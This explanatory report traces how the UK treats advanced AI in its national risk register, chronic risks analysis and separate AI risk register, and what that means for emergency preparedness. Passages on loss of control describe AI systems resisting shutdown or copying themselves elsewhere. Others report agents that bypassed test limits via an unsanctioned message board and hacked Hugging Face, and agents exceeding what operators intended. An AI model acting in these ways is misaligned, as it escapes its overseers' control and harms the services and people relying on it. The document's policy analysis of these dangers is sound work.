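# Advanced AI in national risk registers and government foresight units

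## How risk registers and foresight units work

A national risk register is a government's published list of the most serious risks to the country, with an assessment of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. Officials use it to decide which emergencies to plan for. Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform decisions now, without predicting which future will arrive. Some governments run small offices for it. Officials designed both before anyone had to plan for advanced artificial intelligence, and several governments have since had to fit the subject into one or the other.

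The United Kingdom's register is a good one to learn from because the government publishes its scoring method in some detail. The National Risk Register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, including a national power outage, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026).

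### A power outage, from entry to plan

Officials identify risks for the assessment by asking government departments, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, scientists and industry what could do substantial harm at a national level. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) describes the aim as a range of risks that represents the wider landscape, rather than a complete list, so that a plan made for one emergency will also work in others that are not listed.

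Each risk then gets a lead government department, the ministry that handles the subject day to day, which must assess the risk and plan for it. For a national power outage, this is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the UK government's (2025) update on its response to the Covid-19 public inquiry. An outage on that scale would also stop hospitals, schools and transport, so the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, leads jointly with the energy department.

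The owner then writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2025 register, the outage happens in winter, when demand is high. The whole transmission system fails, and every consumer without a backup generator loses power at once and without warning. The outage disrupts telephone networks and water, sewage, fuel and gas supplies, and people die. Engineers reconnect small pockets of consumers within hours and build a stable "skeletal network" within a few days. Full restoration of power could take up to seven days, and some critical services could take months to recover. The scenario doesn't specify a cause, which could be extreme weather, a cyber attack or a chain of technical faults.

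This scenario is not a forecast. British planners deliberately prepare for something worse than the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which was far shorter. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says restoring power there took 12 to 16 hours, helped by connections to France and Morocco.

Officials now estimate the chance that this particular scenario, not just any power cut, will occur at least once within a set window. The window is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because hostile intentions and methods can change much faster. The percentage falls into one of five bands. The yearly figures below are conversions that assume the chance is the same each year.

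| Score | Chance within the window | Per year, non-malicious (five-year window) | Per year, malicious (two-year window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.04% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 0.04 to 0.2% | 0.1 to 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 0.2 to 1% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 1 to 5.6% | 2.5 to 13% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 5.6% | over 13% |

The top band begins as low as 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. Because the time windows are unequal, a terrorist attack and an industrial accident can get the same likelihood score even though the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

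Officials also estimate the percentage differently for different kinds of risk. They use data, modelling and expert analysis for accidents and natural hazards, but for attacks they assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine the three into a single figure. Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, so the energy department has no past cases to count. The government calls the outage "low likelihood" in its 2026 guide. In Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025), a chart of local risks that uses the same five bands, "low" means 0.2 to 1%. If the national guide uses the word in the same way, the outage scores 2, or between one chance in 2,500 and one in 500 each year. After the Iberian blackout, the government still judged the likelihood of a total loss of power to be low in *NESO's North Hyde report*, a response to a substation failure.

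Officials rate the scenario's impact separately, on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each rating runs from 0 to 5 according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and officials combine the seven into one overall score. For deaths, one to eight fatalities score 1 and more than 1,000 score 5. For economic cost, a score of 1 means millions of pounds and a score of 5 means tens of billions. The national power outage receives a 5, which the government labels catastrophic.

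Independently chaired panels of outside experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the department's work, looking for missing information, uncertain figures and inconsistent impact scores. By June 2025 the government had set up five standing groups for this purpose and was recruiting three more. This review addresses the concern that a department would otherwise be judging its own work, though the department still writes the first draft.

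The two scores place the outage on the likelihood-impact matrix. Both scales are logarithmic, and moving up one likelihood score makes a risk about five times more likely. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, and on the page for each risk they show the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted dot. For the most sensitive subjects, such as attacks on infrastructure, they publish only the average position of a group of risks. The method suits some risks much better than others and is weakest where there is little evidence.

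Placing a risk on the grid is useful only if somebody plans for it. In its July 2025 Resilience Action Plan, the UK government committed to having lead departments plan for every risk in the NSRA. Much of that planning deals with consequences, whatever the cause, because a flood, a cyber attack and a power grid failure can all leave people without water or telephones. For a power outage, the 2025 register calls for working emergency communications, fuel that reaches priority users quickly, humanitarian assistance and support for victims.

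The National Resilience Planning Assumptions link the scenarios to these capabilities by setting out the reasonable worst cases for which government should be ready. Officials measure that readiness in an internal review, the National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). A dedicated red team, which looks for weaknesses in other people's plans, took part for the first time. A parallel exercise has examined local responders on subjects including fuel, telecoms, and gas and electricity supply.

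The Cabinet Office has written an internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds at which it would take over the response from the lead department. Joint boards review the plans and can pass problems up to a committee of ministers. If a reassessment shows that a risk's impact has grown substantially, the government prioritises it for a national exercise.

Outside government, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restore all national electricity demand within five days. It signs contracts with power plants that can start without outside electricity, and it has to show Ofgem, the energy regulator, how it will meet the standard. Few named risks have, as this one does, a company with a legal duty, a deadline and a regulator.

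The published method does not tie a budget to a risk's score. The government publishes its rating of risks such as a power outage, but its capabilities assessment is internal, so outsiders cannot see how well it expects to cope. The Cabinet Office has begun to address this second limit with a programme of independent panels, which it piloted in December 2025. It is also reviewing the NSRA method, and changes due from 2027 may give more weight to several scenarios for each risk.

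### Acute and chronic risks

The government distinguishes acute risks from chronic ones. Acute risks, such as power outages and floods, are discrete, time-limited events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change, are continuous challenges that gradually erode security, the economy or the way of life. Antibiotic resistance is also chronic, and it would make an acute event such as a pandemic deadlier because more patients would die of secondary bacterial infections.

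Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK government moved them to a separate process and published the results in July 2025 as the *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 risks in seven themes and includes AI. Its stated reason is that scoring by probability and impact, as the register's matrix does, works less well for systemic and lasting problems. This is fair up to a point, since it makes little sense to ask how likely climate change is to occur at least once in the next five years.

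The expected response to an acute risk is an emergency plan, while the expected response to a chronic risk is a change in strategy or policy, which is harder to test in an exercise. At each update of the NSRA, the owners of acute risks must provide evidence of how chronic risks feed into their scenarios.

### Foresight, and why a government might want both

The method for chronic risks borrows from foresight. *Thinking About Tomorrow*, a handbook by the Centre for Strategic Futures, the foresight office in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office, contrasts foresight with risk management and contingency planning. Those deal with specific, well-understood events, such as a database break-in, where the outcomes and remedies are fairly clear, whereas foresight deals with trends that interact. In the handbook's example, longer lives, migration caused by climate change and new attitudes to work might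 together upset assumptions about economic growth.

Foresight units often use two techniques, horizon scanning and scenario work. Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change, such as a laboratory result, an odd court case or a new habit among teenagers. Most of what a scanning team collects comes to nothing, so the team needs skill to choose the few items that deserve a closer look. In scenario work, people use some of those items to build several different but coherent accounts of the future.

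Suppose a team wants to know what Britain will need from its electricity grid in 2040. It might pick two uncertainties, such as how fast industry switches to electric power and how freely electricity will flow across borders. Combining a high and a low case of each gives four scenarios. The team describes life in each scenario and asks whether the present investment plan would work there. A plan that works in only one is fragile, however likely that scenario seems. A reasonable worst case differs from these scenarios because it describes one bad event in enough detail to decide how large a response is needed.

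The usual argument for keeping both risk registers and foresight units comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he separated risk, where people do not know the outcome but can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot measure them. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while the founder of a company selling an entirely new kind of product faces uncertainty. The Centre for Strategic Futures defines uncertainty more narrowly, as cases where people can specify neither the probabilities nor the outcomes. It argues that modern planners often mistake uncertainty for risk and model what nobody can reliably quantify.

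A foresight office stands to benefit from that conclusion, and the line is less sharp in practice than in the definition. The power outage has been given a percentage likelihood even though it has never happened in Britain, because engineers understand the grid well enough, and other countries have had enough blackouts, to support a meaningful estimate. The anthropologist Limor Samimian-Darash, whose research on preparedness exercises is cited by the Centre for Strategic Futures, draws a finer distinction between surprises that fit existing categories, as a winter blackout would, and those that fall outside every category the planners have. A longer list of scored events is little help with the second kind.

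A weakness of foresight is that nobody has to act on it, whereas each register entry has an owner who must produce a plan. Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong because they make no predictions. Singapore links foresight to decisions through planning. Officials use foresight projects in long-term masterplans and policy reviews, and use scenarios to test whether current strategies still fit.

### Advanced AI and the risks at issue

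"Advanced AI" has no agreed definition. As of December 2026, it usually refers to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, and to the products that companies build on them. These models write and run software, analyse documents and images, and work as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps and using other programs with little human direction. The definition is deliberately relative because a list of abilities would soon be out of date.

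Misuse, the most familiar of the dangers, is when a person or a state uses AI to do deliberate harm, for example to make a weapon, run a fraud or spread fake video. The UK government gives cyber attacks as its example, because AI can automate them, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled attackers. Misuse fits the register's method for malicious risks reasonably well, because analysts can try to judge an attacker's intent and capability.

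An accident is harm that nobody intended. For example, a model might give a hospital bad advice, or an agent might delete records it was supposed to sort. Accidents are a national concern because many organisations may depend on the same few models, so the harm could be widespread. The worldwide IT outage of July 2024, though not an AI failure, showed how far one fault in shared software can spread, and it led the government to add "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register.

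Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. Unlike in an ordinary accident, people may be unable to fix the problem by switching the system off, because it may have copied itself elsewhere or may act to prevent the shutdown. There is no record of national disasters of this kind, so officials cannot estimate their frequency from past events, and experts disagree widely about the odds. Loss of control is closer to Knight's uncertainty than anything else discussed here, although British officials write scenarios for it in a separate AI risk register.

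Very fast progress makes the other dangers harder to manage. AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, so their abilities may grow faster than governments can assess or regulate them. The last three editions of the British register appeared about a year and a half apart, in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026. Officials update the classified assessment behind it on a rolling basis, but they still ask what could happen within two or five years.

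## The UK National Risk Register: AI as a chronic risk

AI has appeared in every edition of the British register since August 2023, but never as a scored entry with its own worst-case scenario. The government classifies it as a chronic risk, which excludes it from most of the processes that turn an assessment into a plan, because they apply only to acute risks.

### The 2023 and 2025 editions

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) briefly describes AI among the chronic risks, but none of its 89 scored entries is about AI. The news site Tech Monitor (2023) reported that this was AI's first appearance in the register. The register describes AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute" and gives an increase in harmful misinformation and weaker economic competitiveness as examples. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, wrote that AI brought opportunities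 "but also a number of risks".

The government accepted from the start that AI could cause emergencies as well as slow damage. But the 2023 edition of the register was also the first to score only acute risks. The government said this would make the register easier for emergency planners, its main readers, to use, and it promised a separate process for chronic risks. That process took almost two years to produce a published assessment.

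The scored entries were also older than the cover date, because they were based on a classified assessment that officials had finalised in autumn 2022, at about the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. The scoring therefore largely predates the surge of political interest in AI. The foreword would have been much easier to update than the scenarios, which several departments had agreed.

Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, Tech Monitor reported. He wanted the prime minister to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council for AI. Three years later, as a minister, Jones presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, which still listed AI as a chronic risk.

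The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on more frequent reassessment of individual risks. AI remained a chronic risk, because the more frequent reassessment applied to the NSRA, which by then covered only acute risks. In February 2026, in answer to a parliamentary question, a minister neither committed to adding AI loss of control to the next edition nor ruled it out. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister said that officials keep every risk under review, that the 2025 register already refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science ministry's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios.

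### Four pages on AI

The UK government published the separate assessment, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025. It lists 26 risks but has chapters on only 25, because officials were still reviewing their analysis of end-to-end encryption. The four-page AI chapter is in the theme on technology and cyber security.

In their assessment of AI as a chronic risk, UK officials define AI as machines that perform cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and problem-solving, and they focus on frontier AI. The lasting challenges they name are misuse, disruption to society and the economy, and progress that outpaces safety measures.

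The only measurement in the evidence that follows is of the computing power used to train AI models, which doubles every three to four months, or grows eightfold to sixteenfold each year. The rest of the evidence lists harms. Models trained on biased data make unfair decisions, and attackers can "poison" training data to skew what a model produces. Criminals use generative AI to commit fraud and create images of child sexual abuse. Automating office work could reduce employment and therefore income tax receipts, with repetitive jobs in finance and insurance especially exposed.

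Much of the chapter was already out of date when it was published. Eight of its 14 footnotes cite publications from 2023 or earlier. These include the sources for its statement that AI systems can generate content, pass exams and make images from text prompts. The chapter doesn't mention AI agents, although companies were already selling them by July 2025.

The UK government gives three examples of mitigations. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and advises ministers on its findings. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, brings universities, intelligence agencies and industry together to improve cyber resilience. The NHS AI Lab connects health providers with technology companies and has no obvious bearing on frontier models. Officials attach no target or deadline to any of them, and they warn at the front of the document that its mitigations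 may not represent current policy.

The section on the future is just as brief. In the short term, officials expect AI-generated disinformation to increase mistrust and open-source models to make less skilled attackers more capable. In the longer term, they are unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create, and they think an arms race between countries could make agreement on misuse harder to reach.

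A diagram at the end connects AI to seven other risks. Five are also chronic, including organised crime, fraud and the dominance of a few technology companies. The other two are acute: a cyber attack, which AI could make more sophisticated, and a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because someone might use frontier AI to design a bioweapon.

The chapter does not mention loss of control. Its closest reference is the phrase about progress outpacing safety measures, which could equally apply to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The minister's answer in February 2026 shows that the government as a whole had not overlooked the subject. But a water company or local council that relied on the published chapter would learn about bias, fraud and job losses, but not about the risk of an AI system that its operators cannot stop.

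### A method without scores

The UK government does not rank chronic risks or rate their likelihood or impact. To analyse them, the Cabinet Office developed a new method with the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence and runs the government's main foresight team. Officials first reviewed the literature on each risk and asked other departments and academics to challenge their interpretation. To consider how each risk might develop, they used existing government scenarios and held workshops where none existed. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another, and used the results to draw the diagram of connections in each chapter.

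The government's argument that scores work less well for systemic and lasting problems applies to AI. AI could help a fraudster write emails, help someone design a pathogen, or replace insurance clerks. These risks have little in common except the technology, so no single percentage could represent all three.

Officials also suggest a workshop exercise for organisations that want to use the analysis. Participants pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and choose the most challenging one. They trace its consequences from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond, then select three actions to take first. In the sample scenario, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, firms try to hire more defenders, and a shortage of skilled workers leaves many firms exposed.

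The sample shows the method's strength, since a list of separately scored risks would probably miss the link between ransomware and the labour market. But the arrows in the diagrams don't show how large each effect is, so a reader can learn that AI makes cyber attacks worse but not whether they become slightly more common or ten times more common. Readers also can't compare AI with the document's other subjects, such as plant pests and foodborne diseases, to decide which deserves more attention.

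### The 2026 register

The July 2026 register brought AI closer to the scored entries but did not give it a scored entry of its own. The register has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios, and most of the new ones are about digital systems and essential services.

Official accounts differ on how many entries are new. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), a press release, the total is seven. In its guide to the register, the UK government names seven:

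- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- digital resilience failure
- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

But the Cabinet Office also counts a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide's list omits. Together the two documents name eight additions. One possible explanation is that officials treat one of them as a revision of an older entry.

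Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which some information could take years to restore after an attack on the data centres where many companies keep their servers. In the water scenario, an intruder installs destructive software that stops the company from seeing or controlling its equipment, and recovery could take several months. The police would lose access to intelligence, and investigations and prosecutions could be compromised.

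Officials give each of these three attacks a likelihood of 5 to 25% within two years and a moderate impact, meaning up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. They are much less certain about a digital resilience failure, with a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The UK government calls the 5 to 25% band "High" in its guide, but the same band is "highly unlikely" on the intelligence yardstick that officials use for malicious risks.

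The Cabinet Office linked the new cyber entries to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI, and Jones said AI gave criminals new ways to attack. AI therefore enters the 2026 register as something that makes other risks worse. It does so through the evidence that owners of acute risks must give about chronic risks, which the UK government says must cover AI.

The wording is firmer than the language ministers used a few months earlier. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament that policy makers were "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update. Risk owners can decline encouragement more easily than a requirement, though his answer was about a slightly different subject, disasters that coincide or trigger one another.

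In principle this is a sensible way to handle a general-purpose technology, because the people who understand water systems have to consider how AI affects attacks on those systems and can't leave the subject to a technology ministry. But the rule is limited because owners must consider chronic risks as the *Chronic risks analysis* sets them out, and its AI chapter has only two links to acute events and nothing on agents or loss of control. The scoring can also hide what the owners find. If AI raised the chance of the attack on water from 6% to 24%, the likelihood score would still be 4.

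### What an acute entry would add

The difference between the two labels is easiest to see by following AI through the stages that a power outage goes through.

| Stage | Acute risk | AI as a chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact scores | Yes | No |
| Reasonable worst-case scenario | Yes | No |
| Lead department | Must assess the risk and plan for it | The AI chapter names none |
| Planning assumptions | Draw on the worst-case scenarios | Only through acute risks that AI worsens |
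| Capability check | Covers the emergency response | Only through shared response capabilities |
| Public reassessment | About every 18 months | Due before the end of the Parliament |

The government's method implies that AI stays out of the planning assumptions and the capability check, though the government does not say so outright. Both start from emergencies and the response they would need, and a chronic risk has no emergency against which to measure readiness.

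How much this matters depends on what AI might do. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital network, the register already has an acute entry for cyber attacks on health care, and the entry's owner can adjust it and its scenario. An event that AI causes by itself is harder to cover. Suppose an agent copied itself across rented servers and kept working after its operator tried to shut it down. This event might not resemble any attack in the register, since nobody intended it, or an ordinary outage, since the servers would still be running. The rule about chronic risks would not help much, because it only covers how AI changes events already in the register.

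Other chronic risks have closer counterparts among the acute risks. For climate change, heatwaves and three kinds of flood have their own scored entries. For antimicrobial resistance, there are acute entries on pandemics and outbreaks of new diseases. Disinformation was only a chronic risk in 2025, but in 2026 the government added an acute entry on interference in democracy. According to Infosecurity Magazine, this entry covers the "deterioration of the online information space" and attacks on election infrastructure. For AI, the acute entries cover misuse, chiefly in cyber attacks, but none of the entries announced in 2026 is about the failure of an AI system itself.

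That precedent suggests the government could keep AI on the chronic list and also add one acute entry for a serious incident involving an AI agent. It may already have done so in private, since it says it leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register. But the companies and charities that the public register is meant to help could not use a classified entry.

### The complaint about secrecy

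Siân Berry (2026), a Green MP, and three MPs from other parties raised a version of this objection in a letter on 22 April 2026 to Darren Jones, the minister responsible for the register, and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. The letter was mainly about Britain's dependence on foreign technology. The MPs argued that a foreign government could use its laws to make a supplier cut off a service or hand over data, and that the register contained no such scenario, only chronic risks that might make one worse. They called the possibility "specific and acute" and pointed out that it needs different preparation from a cyber attack. For example, a backup system is little use against sanctions if its supplier is in the country imposing them.

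They also complained that the government keeps its strategies for mitigating chronic risks secret, and that the published synopsis gives little idea of what the mitigations are or how well they would work. They asked for the analysis behind four technology risks, including AI, and accepted that parts of it might have to stay confidential. They argued that this secrecy holds back public debate in Britain, while France and Germany discuss the same dependence openly and have begun to replace some of the software.

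The complaint is fair for the AI chapter, which gives three examples of existing activity, with a warning that they may not be current policy, rather than a plan that people outside government could check. The government has published no standard for AI that outsiders could challenge. It keeps its capability assessment for acute risks internal too, but outsiders can still read the scenario for a power outage, see the score and list of response needs, and argue that the government has set its standard too low.

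### The case for the chronic label

The best defence of calling AI a chronic risk is that emergency planners prepare more for consequences than for causes. If an AI-assisted attack cuts off the water, people need bottled water and tankers, as they would after a burst main. On this view, a separate AI entry would mostly duplicate work.

A November 2026 warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, partly supports the register's assumption that AI makes existing weaknesses more dangerous. In its news release *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover and exploit longstanding security weaknesses.

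The chronic label also covers slow harms, such as a gradual loss of office jobs or the growing power of a few technology companies. Moving AI entirely into the acute register, which looks two or five years ahead and only at emergencies, would exclude these harms and probably turn the subject into a branch of cyber security.

The defence is weakest on speed. In October 2026, three months after the register came out, the government announced new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials warned there that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are set up to handle, and that dealing with one would require "new expertise and capabilities". If they are right, general emergency capabilities are not enough, and the argument that causes don't matter does not hold for AI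 agents.

In the announcement, the Cabinet Office also named loss of control, which it described as autonomous systems evading human oversight. It said the government would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against this. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and the government will look at how to identify and report near misses. Most of this is exploratory, but the Cabinet Office, which runs the register, is now preparing for a discrete AI emergency, while the register still describes AI as a continuous challenge that gradually erodes the country's security and way of life.

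### How fast the documents change

In his foreword to the *Chronic risks analysis*, the minister Pat McFadden wrote that each of the risks was evolving "every hour, every day", and that the UK government therefore planned to publish a new analysis before the end of the Parliament. The present Parliament can last until July 2029, so the gap between editions could be up to four years. Officials describe the document as a snapshot and say they do not necessarily aim to keep every risk in it up to date.

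Four years is too long an interval for AI, though it is reasonable for demographic change or biodiversity loss. The chapter gives a doubling time of three to four months for the computing power used in training. At that rate, computing power would double 12 to 16 times between July 2025 and July 2029, an increase of at least 4,000-fold. Growth that fast may well not last, and more computing power does not translate directly into more dangerous systems. But even at half the pace, the increase would be at least 64-fold, and the description of AI as something that passes exams and makes pictures would remain the official public account throughout.

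The main register is updated more quickly, and more frequent reassessment lets officials revise the classified version between editions. This helps with cyber attacks, because the owners of those risks must reassess them. It helps less with AI itself, which is not reassessed in this way. The AI chapter does not mention agents, and fifteen months passed between its publication and the announcement of work on a national incident caused by agents. In that time the government published a new register but did not update the chapter.

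In its November warning, the NCSC also said that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and it called for urgent investment in resilience.

Officials also use a two-year window to score malicious risks. The agency's warning is a reason to review those scores soon, though it doesn't contradict the 5 to 25% likelihood that officials gave in July to attacks on water and data infrastructure. That percentage refers to a specific, severe scenario, while the agency was talking about attacks in general. If the government keeps to its recent pace, the next register will appear in about January 2028, some ten months before the warning's two years end. The next chronic analysis could come out more than half a year after they end.

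## The UK's separate AI risk register and its spending on AI safety

The British government also has a register only for AI risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) introduced it in 2023, and no government has published it. In principle, it could offset much of the disadvantage of classing AI as a chronic risk, because officials can list individual dangers in it and assign each an owner. It is hard to know how far they have done this, because almost all public information about the register comes from ministers' short written answers in Parliament.

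### The Central AI Risk Function

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy officials and AI experts, in autumn 2023 to develop and maintain the register. Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, said in September 2024 that the team's mission was to "continuously identify, assess and prepare for" AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. The register lists risks to national security, the economy and society. Clark said it helped the government track them and reduce their likelihood and impact.

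An earlier minister, Saqib Bhatti, explained in February 2024 how the work is divided. The team assesses risks centrally, monitors those on the register and identifies who in government should own each one, while DSIT handles mitigations that cut across departments, as Parallel Parliament records. Presumably, the health department would own the risk of a faulty diagnostic model, and DSIT would own the risk of a flaw in a widely used general-purpose model.

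This resembles the system of lead departments for acute risks, but ministers have not described any commitment to plan for every entry in the AI register or any challenge by outside experts. They also have not said whether the entries are scored.

The team also gets some information from departments. The Government Digital Service's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* encourages them to log the risks of their own AI projects and share the logs with the team, so that officials can see where mapping causes and designing remedies would be worthwhile. Sharing is voluntary, so a department can withhold information about an embarrassing project.

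The Conservative government had promised in a white paper to publish the register. When an MP asked in 2024 how many risks were on it, DSIT gave no number but said publication would begin that spring, according to Parallel Parliament. Publication did not begin then. In December 2024 Lord Vallance, then science minister in the new Labour government, neither repeated nor withdrew the promise. He said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on their understanding of AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament.

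Officials have a reasonable case for keeping parts of the register secret, since a detailed account of how someone might misuse a model could help them do it. But they could publish an average position for a group of entries, as they do for attacks on infrastructure.

### Loss of control, and one answer to two questions

On 25 February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis disclosed that the AI register includes loss-of-control scenarios. He also said that the register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks" to the country, and added defence to the areas Clark had listed, according to Parallel Parliament. He did not say how many loss-of-control scenarios there are, how severe they are or who is responsible for them.

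On the same day, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister in the department that kept the register, gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. He had just returned from an AI summit in New Delhi, and he welcomed a shift in the international conversation since Britain's 2023 summit, away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards harms that people experience now, such as threats to children. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), also shows him defending the government's testing of models before release, so he was not dismissing the larger dangers. Still, the inclusion of a scenario in a register evidently does not determine what the responsible minister emphasises.

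Parallel Parliament records that Narayan answered two written questions about loss of control on 5 March. One was about the mechanisms that coordinate preparedness across government, and the other was about how DSIT defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. He gave identical answers, which included neither a definition nor a coordinating mechanism. He said many experts take the possibility seriously and that the AI Security Institute is researching both the abilities that might let AI evade human control and the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which funds research into preventing such behaviour, and said the government would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps.

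That is odd, because the government could have named the Central AI Risk Function. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 described the function as working with the institute to coordinate efforts against AI risks, including loss of control. Perhaps officials did not think this work amounted to preparedness, but more probably they used the same stock paragraph twice. Either way, research into whether a model could escape control does not establish which department would act if one did.

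DSIT ministers had not mentioned the register in two earlier answers about risk assessment, although the department had created it for that purpose. In November 2025 a peer asked whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI, a hypothetical system better than people at every cognitive task, could do to national security. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied that the institute's role was to build an evidence base, and Narayan gave a similar reply in January 2026 when asked what assessment his department had made of the risks of AI.

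### The MI5 warning and the RAND study

In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, warned of possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" but that it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm, and that people should expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about it already. McCallum gave no probability, so the speech is poor evidence of how likely the danger is, but it does show that he regarded the subject as part of national defence. When a peer raised the warning in the Lords on 26 January 2026, the minister again pointed to the institute's research, according to Westminster Brief.

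The government had also commissioned more practical advice from the research organisation RAND on how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. RAND Europe published the study in July 2025. The House of Lords Library groups the main recommendations under detection, escalation and containment.

To help detect loss of control, RAND Europe wanted governments and AI developers to agree on a definition of it and on criteria for recognising it. The term's boundaries are unclear. The Library's briefing, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque, or because they trust it too much. A department that considered only the active kind would not report a hospital where staff had stopped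 checking what the software prescribed.

On escalation, developers should have protocols for raising the alarm, and governments should consider mandatory reporting, set up disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers. On containment, developers should prepare measures they can use quickly and adapt, and safety institutes should give priority to research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend.

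Eight months later, in its answers of March 2026, the government could point to little of this. Narayan offered no shared definition. On 18 March an MP asked how the AI Security Institute receives systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan's reply on 27 March cited the institute's close collaboration with leading developers, according to Parallel Parliament. That collaboration is clearly valuable, since the institute's testing has found many vulnerabilities that companies fixed before release. But Narayan named no channel through which companies that aren't developers, such as a water company whose AI agent misbehaved, would report incidents.

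Containment also depends on legal powers. Tom Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The report found that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that existing safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments by AI companies. If that is right, a department responsible for a loss-of-control scenario could write a good plan but be unable to order anyone to carry it out.

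In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

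Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament of several cases over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, in which agents took consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. In each case, people had set a task and left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. He added that, in the institute's testing, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

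The October 2026 announcement on agent incidents and near-miss reporting followed five weeks later and covered subjects that RAND Europe had raised more than fourteen months earlier. Officials may have used the register's scenarios in private, but the order of events suggests that the government responded more to real incidents than to the scenarios.

### A register whose department has gone

By then DSIT, the department that created the register, no longer existed. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had broken it up in July 2026. AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute all moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet does not mention the Central AI Risk Function or its register. Both may well have moved with AI strategy, but DSIT had been responsible for every cross-departmental mitigation,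 and those need a new owner.

The move could help because the Cabinet Office already runs the NSRA. The same department may now hold both assessments, and it could turn a loss-of-control scenario into an acute entry without negotiating with another ministry. The government also announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* that a new AI Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, chaired by Lord Vallance, will direct its AI strategy. Vallance knows about the register because he answered for it in 2024.

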